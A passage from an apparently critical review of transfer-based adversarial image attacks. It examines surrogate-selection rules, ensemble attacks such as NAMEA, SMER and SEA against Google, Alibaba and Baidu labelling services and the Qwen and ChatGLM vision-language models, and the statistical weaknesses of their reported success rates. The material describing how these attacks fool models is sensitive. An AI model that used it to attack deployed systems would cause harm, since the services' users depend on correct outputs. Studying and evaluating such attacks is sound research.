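where c₁ and c₂ are the similarities of the two surrogates to the target, and s is their similarity to each other. Let the first surrogate have c₁ = 0.25. A second one with c₂ = 0.25 and s = 0.3 raises the result from 0.25 to 0.31. With the same c₂ but s = 0.02, the result is 0.35, so a low s does help. But a surrogate with s = 0.02 and c₂ = 0.01, which resembles nothing, lowers the result to 0.18. The rule would prefer this last surrogate to the one with s = 0.3, because it looks only at s.

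Low similarity between surrogates also helps little by itself. Reducing s from 0.2 to 0 raises the result by about 10%, whereas doubling both similarities to the target doubles it. An attacker can't measure c₁ and c₂ without the target's gradients, which is presumably why the rule uses s.

The rule still has a sound justification in coverage. Step 3 always adds the candidate least similar to its closest match in the set, so every candidate left over is at least as similar to some chosen model as the last addition was to its closest match. This guarantee doesn't extend to targets outside the pool.

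Liu and colleagues chose surrogates from a pool of models and tested the attack on the rest. The selection rule had therefore already used the targets' gradients, and it had removed the most unusual models from the targets by making them surrogates. The attack fooled its four surrogates 76.8% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the CNN targets and 80.0% for the transformer targets. Attacks nearly always do better on their surrogates, so the remaining models were probably easier to fool than the chosen ones.

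Their comparisons of different sets support a weaker claim, that a near-duplicate model adds little to a set. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two detectors with very similar designs and gradients, did far worse together than more varied pairs. Results improved as the set grew from two models to four, but a fifth, RTMDet, added very little, which the researchers attribute to the others already covering its gradients. They didn't compare their rule with random choice, or with picking two CNNs and two transformers by hand.

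One of their results even favours the opposite criterion, similarity to the target, which the rule does not include. As a single surrogate, Swin-T beat YOLOv3 against CNN targets, although YOLOv3 is itself a CNN. Their explanation is that Swin-T's gradients are closer to those of the other CNNs in the pool. They also say that surrogates with very different gradients conflict too much to be useful and that a middle range is best, but the selection steps set no lower limit on similarity.

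An attacker could partly fix this by keeping a few models of different kinds out of the selection and checking that each new surrogate helps against them. This would rule out a surrogate that resembles no other model, but the check would still depend on the held-back models resembling the real target.

### Commercial services

A service's model may have an architecture the attacker knows but different training data and labels, and the service may also compress or resize the image before classifying it. A low success rate against the service doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

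*Ensemble Non-Attention* tested image-labelling services from Google, Alibaba and Baidu, using the usual two small CNNs and two small ViTs as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each attack, the researchers picked 100 adversarial images at random and counted a success if the true label was missing from the service's top five. With momentum and resizing, NAMEA succeeded on 55%, 53% and 64% of the images respectively, and SMER on 52%, 48% and 61%.

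With 100 pictures, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so gaps of three to five points are too small to measure. If the two attacks were equally good, NAMEA would lead by three points or more in over a third of tests of this size. Detecting a true three-point gap 80% of the time would take about 4,300 pictures per attack.

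Running both attacks on the same pictures would help, but not enough to rule out chance as the cause of a three-point lead. In the most favourable case, both attacks have the same result on 97 pictures and only NAMEA succeeds on the other three. If the two attacks were equally likely to win each of those three, NAMEA would still win them all one time in eight.

NAMEA also led SMER on all three services with plain I-FGSM, by three to six points, and on the paper's 17 ImageNet targets, by about five. This is some further support for NAMEA, but the results are not independent, because the attacks and surrogates are the same and the pictures may be as well. NAMEA is probably the better attack, but the service tests add little to the evidence from the ImageNet tests.

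The same data do support the conclusion that, against these services, the base attack mattered more than the rule for combining surrogates. Adding momentum and resizing raised NAMEA's success rates from 30%, 26% and 37% to 55%, 53% and 64%. These gains of 25 points or more are well beyond chance at this sample size.

The absolute rates are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often clean pictures fail the test. A service may call a clean picture of a sled dog "snow" and "mammal", which the rule would count as a successful attack. The weakest attack on each service should cause at least as many failures as no attack, so its success rate is a rough upper limit on the clean failure rate. These limits are 22% for Google, 19% for Alibaba and 28% for Baidu. Most of NAMEA's successes are therefore probably real, but perhaps a third or more could be pictures that would have failed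 the test without an attack.

Yang and colleagues tried SEA on two models that answer questions about pictures, Qwen and ChatGLM, at 16/255. They asked each model for a one-word English label and counted any change from the original picture's label as a success. On 100 pictures, SEA succeeded 52% of the time on Qwen and 50% on ChatGLM. A plain average of four fixed CNNs succeeded 40% and 39% of the time.

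Gaps of 11 or 12 points are more convincing than gaps of three, though if the attacks were equally good, a gap that large in SEA's favour would still appear about one time in twenty. The counting rule is also generous, because it counts a changed label as a success even when a chat model answers "dog" for one picture and "husky" for the other, and neither answer is wrong. Sending slightly noisy copies of the originals would show how often the wording changes without an attack. Yang and colleagues also report that SEA beat the plain average on Google's and Baidu's image services.

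Cai and colleagues achieved the highest success rate on a service, changing Google's top label on 91% of 100 pictures at a budget of 12/255. They used only pictures that the service had already labelled correctly, which avoids the problem with clean failures. But this is not a pure transfer attack, because it uses the service's answers. It first builds an image with equal weights on the 20 surrogates. If that image fails, the attack builds one image with a surrogate's weight raised and another with it lowered, sends both to the service and keeps the better one. It needed 2.9 queries per picture on average.

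Those few queries can raise the success rate considerably. On VGG-19, the targeted version of the attack succeeded 54% of the time on the first try and 96% within 50 queries. Cai and colleagues don't give the first-try rate for Google, so their 91% can't be compared with the rates of attacks that never query the target.
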